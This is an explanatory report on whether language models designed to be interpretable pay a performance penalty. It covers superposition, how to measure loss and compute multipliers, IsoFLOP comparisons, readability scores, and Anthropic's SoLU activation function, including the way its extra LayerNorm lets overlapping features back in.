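# The performance cost of language models built to be readable

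## Why a readable language model might perform worse

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Nearly all the large ones use the same basic design, the transformer. The people who train a transformer can inspect every number inside it, but they mostly cannot explain from those numbers why the model produced one word rather than another. Interpretability research tries to find such explanations.

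Most of this research is post-hoc interpretability, which looks for structure in an ordinary model after training. A smaller line of work builds readable architectures, which are models designed so that people can interpret their internal parts directly. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two approaches by cause and effect. A readable architecture uses its interpretable parts in its own computation, so changing one of them changes the output. A post-hoc explanation usually describes the model's computation with a separate tool, and the description can be wrong.

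The usual worry about readable architectures is that they predict text less well than an ordinary transformer given the same resources, a shortfall called the performance penalty. Gao and colleagues recount that earlier models simple enough to be transparent, such as those that add up one separate curve per input, could not handle complex language tasks at all.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary has fifty thousand or more tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a sentence, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

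The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, most of which are weights in large matrices. Training runs the model over a lot of text and adjusts the parameters slightly at each step to make the actual next tokens more probable. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (flops) this takes. In an ordinary transformer, every weight takes part in processing every token, so compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. In some readable designs, compute doesn't follow this relationship to model size, so a comparison "at the same resources" depends on which resource the experimenter holds fixed.

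Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was 0.5 and 1.39 if it was 0.25. A model's loss is the average over many tokens, which for these two would be 1.04. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, about 2.8 in this case, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is effectively choosing among. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 10.8 nats.

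No language model reaches zero loss, because language is partly unpredictable. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) compared four families of openly available models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that loss falls steadily as models get wider but approaches a value above zero. They attribute this remaining loss, at least in part, to uncertainty in the text. A larger or better model can remove only the loss above this floor, called the excess loss. Differences in loss between two good models therefore tend to look tiny, so researchers convert them into differences in size or compute to judge how much they matter.

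### Inside one transformer layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and there is one for every position in the text.

A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the stream. In "Maria lost her keys, so she", attention can carry information about Maria to the position of "she". The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear activation function, and multiplies by a second matrix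 to produce what it adds back. Each number in the middle of the MLP is a neuron. A common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. After the last layer, another matrix, the language-model head, turns the stream into a score for every token, and a normalizing step turns the scores into probabilities.

Neurons are the natural place to look for meaning because the MLP's activation function acts on each one separately. In the residual stream, by contrast, one could rotate the axes, undo the rotation in the neighboring matrices and get exactly the same outputs, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual numbers to stand for anything. *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, makes this argument and also describes how progress had stalled at the MLP. Researchers at Anthropic had already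 taken apart small transformers that contained only attention, but they could not do the same with MLPs because too many of the neurons made no sense.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. It is simpler to suppose that the network has put separate features on one neuron than that some hidden common thread links them. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". Polysemantic neurons appear to be especially common in language models.

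The superposition hypothesis offers a reason. It holds that a network can lower its loss by tracking more features, and that there are far more useful features than neurons. A network that tracks more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues from the pigeonhole principle. Sharing neurons is workable because most features are rare, and two features that almost never occur together seldom interfere with each other.

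Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on networks small enough to understand completely. They generated artificial data in which each feature was either absent (zero) or had a random value between 0 and 1, and they varied how often features were absent. The network had to compress these values into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the output. In one case, with five features and two hidden units, the trained network stored only the two most important features when all five were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

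An idealized version of the pentagon shows how this can work. It has five features, A to E, and two hidden units, called neurons here. Each feature, when present at full strength, sets the neurons to the values in the first two columns below. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each neuron's current value by the feature's value for that neuron and adds the two products.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading when only A is present | Reading when A and C are present |
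|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Neither neuron can be interpreted alone, since the first responds to all five features and the second to four. The readout still works when only A is present. ReLU sets negative readings to zero, and subtracting 0.31 from every reading before applying ReLU removes the false readings for B and E, though it also shrinks A to 0.69. When A and C are present together, the same procedure reports B, which is absent, and misses both A and C. This error, called interference, is infrequent. Two or more features coincide about 8% of the time if each is present one time in ten, and about 0.1% of the time if each is present one time in a hundred. Some of those coincidences cause no error, such as A with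 B, which reads back correctly.

The hidden units in this experiment had no activation function, so they were not quite like the neurons in an MLP. Elhage and colleagues repeated it with ten features and five hidden neurons, each with a ReLU. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron in the best network they found was dedicated to a single feature. When features were present 5% to 8% of the time, the best network stored eight features and all five neurons were polysemantic. They also showed that a network can compute with shared neurons as well as store features in them. Computing a feature's absolute value takes two dedicated neurons, so forty dedicated neurons could handle only twenty features, but a network with forty neurons learned to handle more.

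### What a ban on sharing would cost

If this is why neurons are hard to read, then making them readable should worsen performance. Without overlap, the five-feature network can store only two features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out a smaller case exactly, with a single neuron and two independent features, each present with probability *p*. Without sharing, the neuron stores one feature, the network treats the other as always absent, and the expected squared error is *p*. With sharing, one feature pushes the neuron to +1 and the other to −1, and the network errs only when both are present and cancel out, which gives an error of 2*p*². For features present one time in a hundred, preventing sharing raises the error from 0.0002 to 0.01, a factor of fifty. The advantage of sharing disappears only once features are present half the time.

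Language has many features much rarer than one in a hundred. Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that language models know about people who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. Penalizing hidden activity could remove superposition from the paper's toy networks, but it raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition from real models without adding neurons would greatly reduce performance, because a model with superposition probably performs like a much larger model without it. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* was more pessimistic, suggesting that building models with one meaning per neuron may be impractical until developers have orders of magnitude more compute.

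Some evidence suggests that the cost would grow with size. Liu and colleagues trained toy networks of the same kind at many widths and controlled how much the features overlapped. With strong overlap, doubling the width halved the loss across a wide range of data. With weak overlap, the improvement depended on how common each feature was. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.2, their rule implies that doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss. In that case, a network without superposition would fall further behind as it got wider.

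The evidence from real language models is less direct. Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91 to the four model families, close to the value of 1 expected under strong overlap, but they treated tokens as the features and measured overlap only in the language-model head. Shi and colleagues note that this leaves out the intermediate layers. The comparison also included no language model trained with superposition removed, an experiment that would settle the size of the penalty.

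Elhage and colleagues also identified a gap in their toy-model argument. It holds the number of neurons fixed, but a developer's costs depend on the amount of arithmetic, and an ordinary transformer does the same arithmetic for a neuron whether or not it is active. If hardware could skip inactive neurons without overhead, each polysemantic neuron could be split into several dedicated ones with no extra arithmetic, because only the relevant one would run. Mixture-of-experts models can skip some neurons, since they divide the MLP into blocks and run only a few per token. Elhage and colleagues expected such models to have less superposition, but four years later Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect a performance penalty at equal neuron count, but the case is much weaker at equal compute, at least on paper.

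### The possibility that readability is free

Neurons may also mix features for reasons that don't help performance. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights can still place several features on the same neuron, and some kinds of training noise or regularization keep them there. This mixing adds no capacity, so a designer could remove it without hurting performance. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from these causes and how much from a shortage of neurons.

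In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues based a research program on the hope that there may be many models that perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. They reasoned that ordinary training does not favor the easier ones. They compared an interpretability researcher to an engineer who must decipher a program but can also design the computer it runs on.

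In a small-scale experiment summarized by Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The neurons became less mixed, and accuracy improved rather than fell, with the largest gains where many features had been competing for each neuron. The experiment used logic tasks and classifiers rather than language models, and a network with more neurons may run slower on ordinary hardware even if it has the same number of nonzero weights.

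### Where a designer can intervene

Interpreting an ordinary model after training avoids the performance penalty. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions, ideally one per feature. But the approximation leaves out part of what the model computes, and nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a very large model might need a set of directions a thousand or more times larger than the layer it describes.

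A designer who would rather change the model has several places to do it:

- The activation function can favor one strongly active neuron over many weakly active ones, which is the idea behind SoLU.
- The path to the output can be a plain weighted sum, so that each earlier word makes a separate and visible contribution to the prediction.
- A designer can derive the layers from a stated mathematical objective, which gives every operation a known purpose before training starts.
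- Training can hold almost all the weights at zero, leaving each neuron with so few connections that a person can trace a circuit, the subset of units and connections behind one behavior.
- The channels between components can consist of separate streams or a fixed list of codes instead of one shared vector, so that it is easier to tell what passed from where to where.
- Just before the output, a designer can insert a layer of concepts with human names and make the prediction depend on them, often with an uninterpreted channel alongside to carry whatever the names leave out.

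## How the penalty is measured

Researchers who try one of these design changes have to compare the result with an ordinary transformer. They report the comparison in four main ways:

- The loss gap at equal size is the readable model's loss minus the loss of an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, trained on the same text. Measuring it takes only two training runs, but nobody can tell from a gap of 0.05 nats alone whether the cost is large.
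- The size multiplier is the size of the ordinary model that reaches the same loss, divided by the readable model's size. A readable model with a billion parameters that predicts as well as an ordinary one with 500 million has a size multiplier of 0.5.
- The compute multiplier is how many times more training compute the readable model needs to reach the same loss as an ordinary one.
- Benchmark scores are results on tests such as exam questions, trivia or arithmetic. They are closer than loss to what users care about, but harder to convert into size or compute.

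A penalty shows up as a size multiplier below 1 or a compute multiplier above 1. Papers on improved architectures often invert the compute multiplier. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026), a multiplier of 1.25 means that the standard transformer needs 1.25 times as much compute as the new design.

To calculate a size multiplier, researchers train ordinary models of several sizes and estimate which size would match the readable model's loss. Elhage and colleagues trained theirs roughly a factor of four apart, up to about 50 billion parameters. In most cases, a 5% change in effective size corresponded to a loss difference of only about 0.01 nats, on losses of 1.6 to 3 nats.

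### Loss gaps and compute multipliers

As training compute grows, loss falls roughly along a power law towards a floor:

L(C) = L_floor + A·C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and the second term is the excess loss. A sets the size of the excess loss, and α sets how quickly it falls as compute increases. If α is 0.1, a 1,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by 1,000^(−0.1), or about 0.5.

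Suppose a readable model needs *m* times as much compute as an ordinary one at every scale. With compute C, it then does only as well as an ordinary model with compute C/*m*:

L_readable(C) = L(C/m) = L_floor + m^α · A·C^(−α)

Subtracting the ordinary model's loss leaves the gap:

L_readable(C) − L(C) = (m^α − 1) · A·C^(−α)

The gap is therefore a fixed share of the ordinary model's excess loss. With *m* = 2 and α = 0.1, the share is 2^0.1 − 1, or about 7.2%. If the ordinary model's excess loss is 1 nat, the gap is 0.072 nats. After a 1,000-fold increase in compute, the excess loss falls to 0.5 nats and the gap halves to 0.036 nats. The readable model still needs twice the compute, so a smaller loss gap does not prove that the penalty has shrunk.

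A constant gap, by the same formula, would mean that the penalty was growing:

| Compute, relative to the start | Excess loss of the ordinary model (nats) | Loss gap if the compute multiplier stays at 2 | Compute multiplier if the loss gap stays at 0.072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.072 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.036 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.018 | 12 |

The conversion between excess loss and compute depends heavily on α. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that excess loss falls as compute to the power −1/6 when developers divide compute optimally between model size and training text. At that exponent, a compute multiplier of 2 corresponds to about 12% more excess loss rather than 7.2%, and a gap of 7.2% would imply a multiplier of only about 1.5.

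Liu and Gore also expect changes in architecture to alter A but not α. If they are right, a readable model's compute multiplier is the same at every scale. At their exponent, a 10% larger A means about 1.8 times the compute. But Chen and colleagues report cases where a change in architecture altered the exponent, and the multiplier changed steadily with scale. In those cases, a multiplier holds only at the loss where it was measured. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5.

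### The IsoFLOP procedure

The formula assumes that each model's compute is divided well between model size and training text. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Training takes about six flops per parameter per token, so 10^19 flops will train a 100-million-parameter model on about 17 billion tokens, or a billion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion. The best split can differ between architectures. Chen and colleagues settled on 5 tokens per parameter for a standard transformer and 6 to 8 for most of their variants. Comparing two models of the same size trained on the same text may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

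Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced a way to find the best split, which researchers call the IsoFLOP procedure because it holds flops equal:

1. Fix a compute budget.
2. Train models of several sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allows.
3. Plot the final loss against the logarithm of model size. The points form a U shape, because the smallest models have too little capacity and the largest have seen too little text. Fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best loss for that budget.
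4. Repeat with other budgets and join the minima into one curve of best loss against compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 flops, and models of up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that developers should increase model size and training tokens in equal proportion.

Running the procedure on a readable architecture and an ordinary one produces two curves. The vertical distance between them is the loss gap at equal compute, and the horizontal distance gives the compute multiplier. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) applies this method to models whose neurons send only on-or-off pulses. These models are designed to save energy rather than to be readable, but the measurement works the same way. With 10^19 flops, the best spiking model reached a loss of 3.061 nats. The same kind of model with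 ordinary activations reached 3.177 nats with 10^18 flops and 3.030 with 3 × 10^18. A straight line between those two points, drawn against the logarithm of compute, crosses 3.061 at about 2.4 × 10^18 flops, so the spiking model needed about four times the compute to reach the same loss.

The same calculation at a budget of 3 × 10^18 flops gives a multiplier of about 6.5. The multiplier and the loss gap both fell between those two budgets, so the penalty did shrink, though Saunders and colleagues trained each baseline configuration only once.

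Straight-line readings are biased because the true curve bends below the line. *LeRoPE* (2026), a paper on how transformers encode word position, notes that this exaggerates the advantage of an improved design when the trained models are a factor of ten or more apart in compute. For a readable model that does worse than its baseline, the bias understates the penalty, because the ordinary model reaches the target loss with less compute than the line indicates.

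Fitting a parabola introduces another error, because the real U is not symmetric. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, refitted published data from Meta's Llama 3 and found that parabolas overestimated the best number of training tokens by about 60%. Training with that many tokens would waste only 6.5% of the compute, because loss changes slowly near the bottom of the U. An error of that size hardly matters if a readable model needs twice the compute, but it could account for most of a 5% penalty. Czech and colleagues recommend fitting one formula to all the runs at once, with a floor, a term that shrinks as model size grows and a term that shrinks as the number of training tokens grows.

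Such a fit also estimates the floor, which the formula above uses to convert a loss gap into compute. The estimates are rough. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) puts the floor for its ordinary transformers at 1.86 nats, with a 90% interval from about 1.52 to 1.93. If an ordinary model has a loss of 2.70, α is 0.1 and a readable model is 0.05 nats worse, the compute multiplier is about 1.5 with a floor of 1.52 and 1.9 with a floor of 1.93. Reading the multiplier directly from two measured curves requires no estimate of the floor, as long as the curves cover the same range of losses.

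### Counting parameters

A sparse model and a dense model can be "the same size" in total weights or in nonzero weights. In the sparsest models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so a model with a million nonzero weights has a billion weights in total. The size of the penalty for such a model would depend almost entirely on whether it was compared with a dense model of a million parameters or one of a billion.

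Matching models on nonzero weights also means that a researcher could reduce the apparent penalty just by making the model larger. Gao and colleagues found that adding zero weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved the loss, because training had more positions to choose from. Ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros, so the compute needed for training depends on the total number of weights. Comparing models by compute rather than size avoids this problem, provided that the count includes every operation the hardware performs.

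Dense models raise a similar question about whether to count the vocabulary matrices, which turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. These matrices can hold much of a small model's parameters. Saunders and colleagues analyzed one set of runs with three ways of counting parameters. They estimated that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power 0.75 when they counted neither matrix, 0.62 when they counted one and 0.56 when they counted both.

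Fixed-size additions can also distort the trend with scale. The concept layer that Madsen and colleagues add takes up about 89% of all parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and about 4% in their 8-billion-parameter one. They point out that this handicaps the smallest readable models and makes their loss appear to fall faster with compute than it would at larger sizes. Part of the trend comes from the layer taking up less of the model, so the trend alone doesn't show that the penalty disappears with scale.

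### Tuning both models

Training settings such as the learning rate need to be adjusted for each architecture, because reusing the standard transformer's settings can make a new design look worse than it is. When Chen and colleagues reused them for one of their variants, its loss rose by 0.0078 nats at a small size, and its growing advantage over the standard transformer disappeared.

A weak baseline hides a penalty. Gundlach and colleagues tested common improvements made to transformers since 2017, including newer activation functions and ways of normalizing the numbers inside the network. On small models, most of these cut compute by less than a factor of two, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten. A readable model that includes several of them could match an older transformer while still needing a few times the compute of a modern one. Chen and colleagues cite findings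 that the Muon optimizer is about 40% more compute-efficient than the usual AdamW, so a fair comparison also trains the readable model and the baseline with the same optimizer.

Random variation between runs also limits how small a difference a comparison can detect. When Saunders and colleagues repeated four of their runs with different random seeds, the loss varied by up to 0.003 nats. At an excess loss of 1 nat and an α of 0.1, that variation is equivalent to a change of about 3% in compute.

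### Training an ordinary twin

The safest baseline is an ordinary model that the same team trains on the same data, with only the readable part removed. Without one, the effects of the architecture and the training data are hard to separate. Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model that matched GPT-3 13B, an OpenAI model from 2020, on a collection of benchmarks with roughly 20 times less compute. They call this comparison only indicative because the two models were trained on different text. Using curves fitted to results on the same benchmarks, they estimated that their model needed 2.5 to 3.5 times less compute than their own standard transformer. Most of the apparent advantage over GPT-3 therefore came from something other than the new architecture.

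A design that changes several things at once needs several baselines to separate their effects. The spiking models of Saunders and colleagues, for example, also replace attention with RWKV, a recurrent design that carries information forward through the text in a running state. At 10^19 flops, the spiking model was 0.39 nats worse than an ordinary transformer. A comparison with RWKV without spikes showed that 0.16 nats of this gap came from giving up attention. That part stayed roughly constant at every budget, while the part due to spiking fell from 0.34 to 0.23 nats as compute increased.

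Losses are also comparable only when they measure the same thing. Predicting Python code is a different task from predicting web text, with a different lowest achievable loss. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, need a different estimate of loss. Madsen and colleagues trained both diffusion and next-token models, and compared each readable model only with an ordinary model of the same type.

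### What benchmarks add

Average loss can hide a weakness in one skill, so Elhage and colleagues also tested their models on seven benchmarks. Performance was similar on most, but the readable models seemed better at arithmetic and the ordinary ones at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Models with the same loss can also differ in overall benchmark performance. For example, one of Chen and colleagues' variants scored slightly higher than a standard transformer with the same loss.

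Benchmarks can make a loss gap look smaller or larger than it is. In a multiple-choice test, a model gets the point if it gives the right option the highest probability. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the score does not change, although the loss on that answer rises from 0.11 to 0.51 nats. A task that requires ten correct tokens in a row can make the gap look larger. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time completes the task about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it completes the task about 35% of the time, though the average loss on those tokens may have risen by only about 0.05 nats.

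### Scoring readability

A performance penalty is justified only if the model becomes easier to understand. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could replace any neural network with a linear regression, which would be very interpretable but probably perform terribly. Researchers therefore also need to score readability, and they use four main kinds of score.

The most direct way to measure readability is to have people judge it. Elhage and colleagues took 60 neurons from each readable model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart, at five model sizes, and shuffled them so that raters did not know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes reading about 20 text excerpts in which it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The three raters were among the paper's authors, and their standards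 differed. One marked about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%.

Elhage and colleagues have since become more pessimistic about this measure. It covers only a neuron's strongest activations, and a neuron that has one clear meaning when strongly active may respond to many different things when weakly active. They had hoped that neurons with clear strong activations would also have clear weak ones, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to have clear strong activations.

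Circuit size measures readability by counting connections instead of relying on a rater's judgment. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still reach a set loss, removing units by freezing them at their average values. The score is the average number of connections left across the tasks. A smaller circuit is easier to trace, but Gao and colleagues call its size "only a proxy" for interpretability, since the units inside it can still have several meanings. They also consider freezing an imperfect test of whether the circuit works the way the full model does. To check that people could follow the circuits, they studied three by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit.

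Automated ratings use a language model as the judge, so they can score thousands of units. Madsen and colleagues train their models with named concepts, each of which raises or lowers the scores of particular output tokens. They show a language model the concept's name, its description and the tokens it raises most, and ask for a rating from 1 to 5. The rating depends on how reliable the judge is. It also covers only the tokens a concept raises, so a concept named "music" could get a 5 even if it was often active in text about something else.

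The last kind of score is the share of the output that the readable parts explain. Madsen and colleagues split each output token's score into contributions from named concepts, concepts the model learned without names, and a remainder. Their measure is the sum of the absolute values of the first two contributions divided by the sum for all three. If the contributions are 1, 8 and 1, the measure is 90%, although the named concepts account for only 10% of the total. Training also directly pushes the remainder towards zero, so a high share partly reflects how well training met that objective.

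Improving one score can also lower another. Madsen and colleagues found that, for a fixed compute budget, larger models trained on less text separated named and unnamed concepts better, while smaller models trained on more text had concepts that better matched their names.

A weak model could have small circuits simply because it does less, so readability scores also need a fair comparison. Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with about the same loss, and plotted loss against circuit size for many models. Setting more weights to zero at a fixed total size gave smaller circuits but a worse loss. Increasing the total size let them get smaller circuits at the same loss, an improvement they could see only by measuring both.

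## An activation function that discourages mixed neurons: SoLU

The simplest design change replaces the MLP's activation function and leaves the rest of the transformer alone. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. On its own, SoLU made neurons easier to interpret but noticeably worsened the model's performance. Adding a normalization step restored performance, but probably by letting overlapping features back in where the raters could not see them.

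### How SoLU works

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a fraction between 0 and 1, so GeLU passes on nearly all of a large positive value and almost none of a large negative one. It treats each neuron separately. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of values for all the neurons in the layer. Softmax also gives each neuron a fraction, but the fractions add up to 1. Each neuron's fraction is e raised to the power of its value, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the neurons. A large value in one neuron therefore lowers every other neuron's fraction.

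Three inputs to a layer of four neurons show the effect:

| Input | Softmax fractions | SoLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first row, the neurons at 4 lose about half their value and the neurons at 1 lose about 98% of theirs, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes about 80 to 1. In the second row, a neuron that is active alone keeps 95% of its value. In the third, where activity is spread evenly, every neuron keeps only a quarter. SoLU therefore weakens a feature spread over many neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron, so training should favor giving important features their own neurons.

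Real layers have thousands of neurons, so the values must be larger to have the same effect. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a neuron's value must be about 8 for SoLU to keep half of it when all the other neurons are at zero.

### The penalty and the extra LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller (a size multiplier of 0.5 to 0.7). Trained on the same text, a SoLU model would need about 1.4 to 2 times the compute of an ordinary model with the same loss. Performance dropped more in larger models, as one would expect if overlap between features becomes more valuable as networks grow.

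Elhage and colleagues then added a layer normalization, or LayerNorm, directly after the activation function. LayerNorm takes a list of numbers, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Transformers already use it elsewhere to keep values in a stable range, and the team hoped it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. The function they used for most of their experiments was:

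f(x) = LayerNorm(SoLU(x))

With this change, the size multiplier stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 at every size from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, which in most cases meant a loss within 0.01 nats of the ordinary model's. At 50 billion parameters it was 1.01. There may be a slight trend in SoLU's favor at larger sizes, but the team thought it was more likely random noise. The only clear benchmark differences were on arithmetic and TriviaQA, as described earlier.

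If anything, the comparison was slightly unfair to SoLU, because both kinds of model used training settings that the team had inherited from its earlier ordinary transformers and had not tuned for SoLU. Computing the softmax slowed training by less than 1%. SoLU no longer had a performance penalty by any of the usual measures, across a 5,000-fold range of model sizes.

### What the raters found

In the blinded rating study described earlier, SoLU raised the share of neurons marked as interpretable from about 35% to about 60% in the four models with 1 to 40 layers. In the 64-layer model, which has 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

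With 60 neurons per model, the gap at 64 layers comes to about five neurons, which could easily be chance. The gap in the smaller models is about three times as wide and appeared at all four sizes, so chance is a much less likely explanation there. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank. Larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognize in two minutes, or something about very deep models or their training may weaken SoLU's effect. The gain was still strong at 12 billion parameters, so an experiment that stopped there would have missed the decline.

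To separate the effects of the two changes, the team also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function. Its neurons scored about halfway between the ordinary model's and the SoLU model's. Some of the gain in readability therefore seems to come from LayerNorm rather than competition between neurons, although this result is also based on only 60 neurons.

All three raters marked about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable, but they disagreed about the ordinary neurons. The strictest rater was less willing than the others to ignore weak activations. SoLU shrinks these, so it may have hidden what that rater objected to.

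The SoLU models were also useful for exploration. In a one-layer model, the team found a neuron that fired on text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. The neuron's output weights fit this reading, since they raised the probability of mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words. In larger models, some early neurons recognized words made of several tokens or a token in a particular language. Separate neurons fired on "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, but none of them fired on the English word. Some middle-layer neurons responded to more abstract properties, such as whether a number counts people. Late neurons often did the reverse of the early ones, helping to write out a word token by token. Despite considerable effort, the team had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of ordinary models, but many neurons in that layer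 were easy to understand in SoLU models.

### How LayerNorm lets overlapping features through

LayerNorm's output depends only on the relative sizes of the numbers in its input. If every number is ten times larger, the mean and standard deviation are too, so the output is the same. LayerNorm therefore undoes much of SoLU's effect on a spread-out feature, which is mainly to shrink it.

The table below follows three inputs through both steps. It leaves out the learned scale and offset that LayerNorm usually applies at the end.

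| Active features | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with its own neuron | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| One spread over neurons 2 and 3 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Both | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

1. SoLU reduces the spread-out feature to 0.37 on each of its neurons, about a tenth of the value that the dedicated neuron reaches.
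2. Someone reading the neurons at this point sees only faint activity. Elhage and colleagues interpreted the values at this point, before the extra LayerNorm.
3. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, which is small because all the values are small. The faint pattern comes out as strong overall as the dedicated feature, and the later layers receive it at full strength.
4. If the dedicated feature is active at the same time, its large value sets the scale, and the spread-out feature almost disappears. Neurons 2 and 3 end up at −0.57, compared with −0.58 when the spread-out feature is absent.

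Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels any factor common to the whole list. LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) therefore equals LayerNorm(x · exp(x)), so a model that used x · exp(x) as its activation function would train identically, even though that function has no competition between neurons. The softmax total changes only the values that a researcher reads. Large values still dominate after LayerNorm because x · exp(x) grows steeply.

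Elhage and colleagues suggested that a SoLU model has two tiers of features. First-tier features line up with neurons and dominate whenever they are active. Second-tier features are spread over many neurons and matter mainly when no first-tier feature is active. Their small activations are what this report calls an uninterpreted channel.

The team looked for evidence by comparing text excerpts at many activation levels before and after LayerNorm. One member took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand excerpts by whether they fitted this reading. Among the weak activations, excerpts that did not fit were much more common after LayerNorm than before. He knew whether each excerpt came from before or after LayerNorm, which could have biased his judgment, but the difference was large enough that the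 team believed it was real. They concluded that the model probably contains many features that are essential to its loss and arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss these features entirely and believe they had understood everything.

The rating study could not have detected this because it covered only strong activations, a weakness that later made the team doubt the study. An activation function that makes strong activations easier to interpret and hides the rest will score well whether or not its neurons have a single meaning. The increase from 35% to 60% therefore shows that more neurons have a clear main meaning, which is useful, but it does not show that more neurons have only one meaning.

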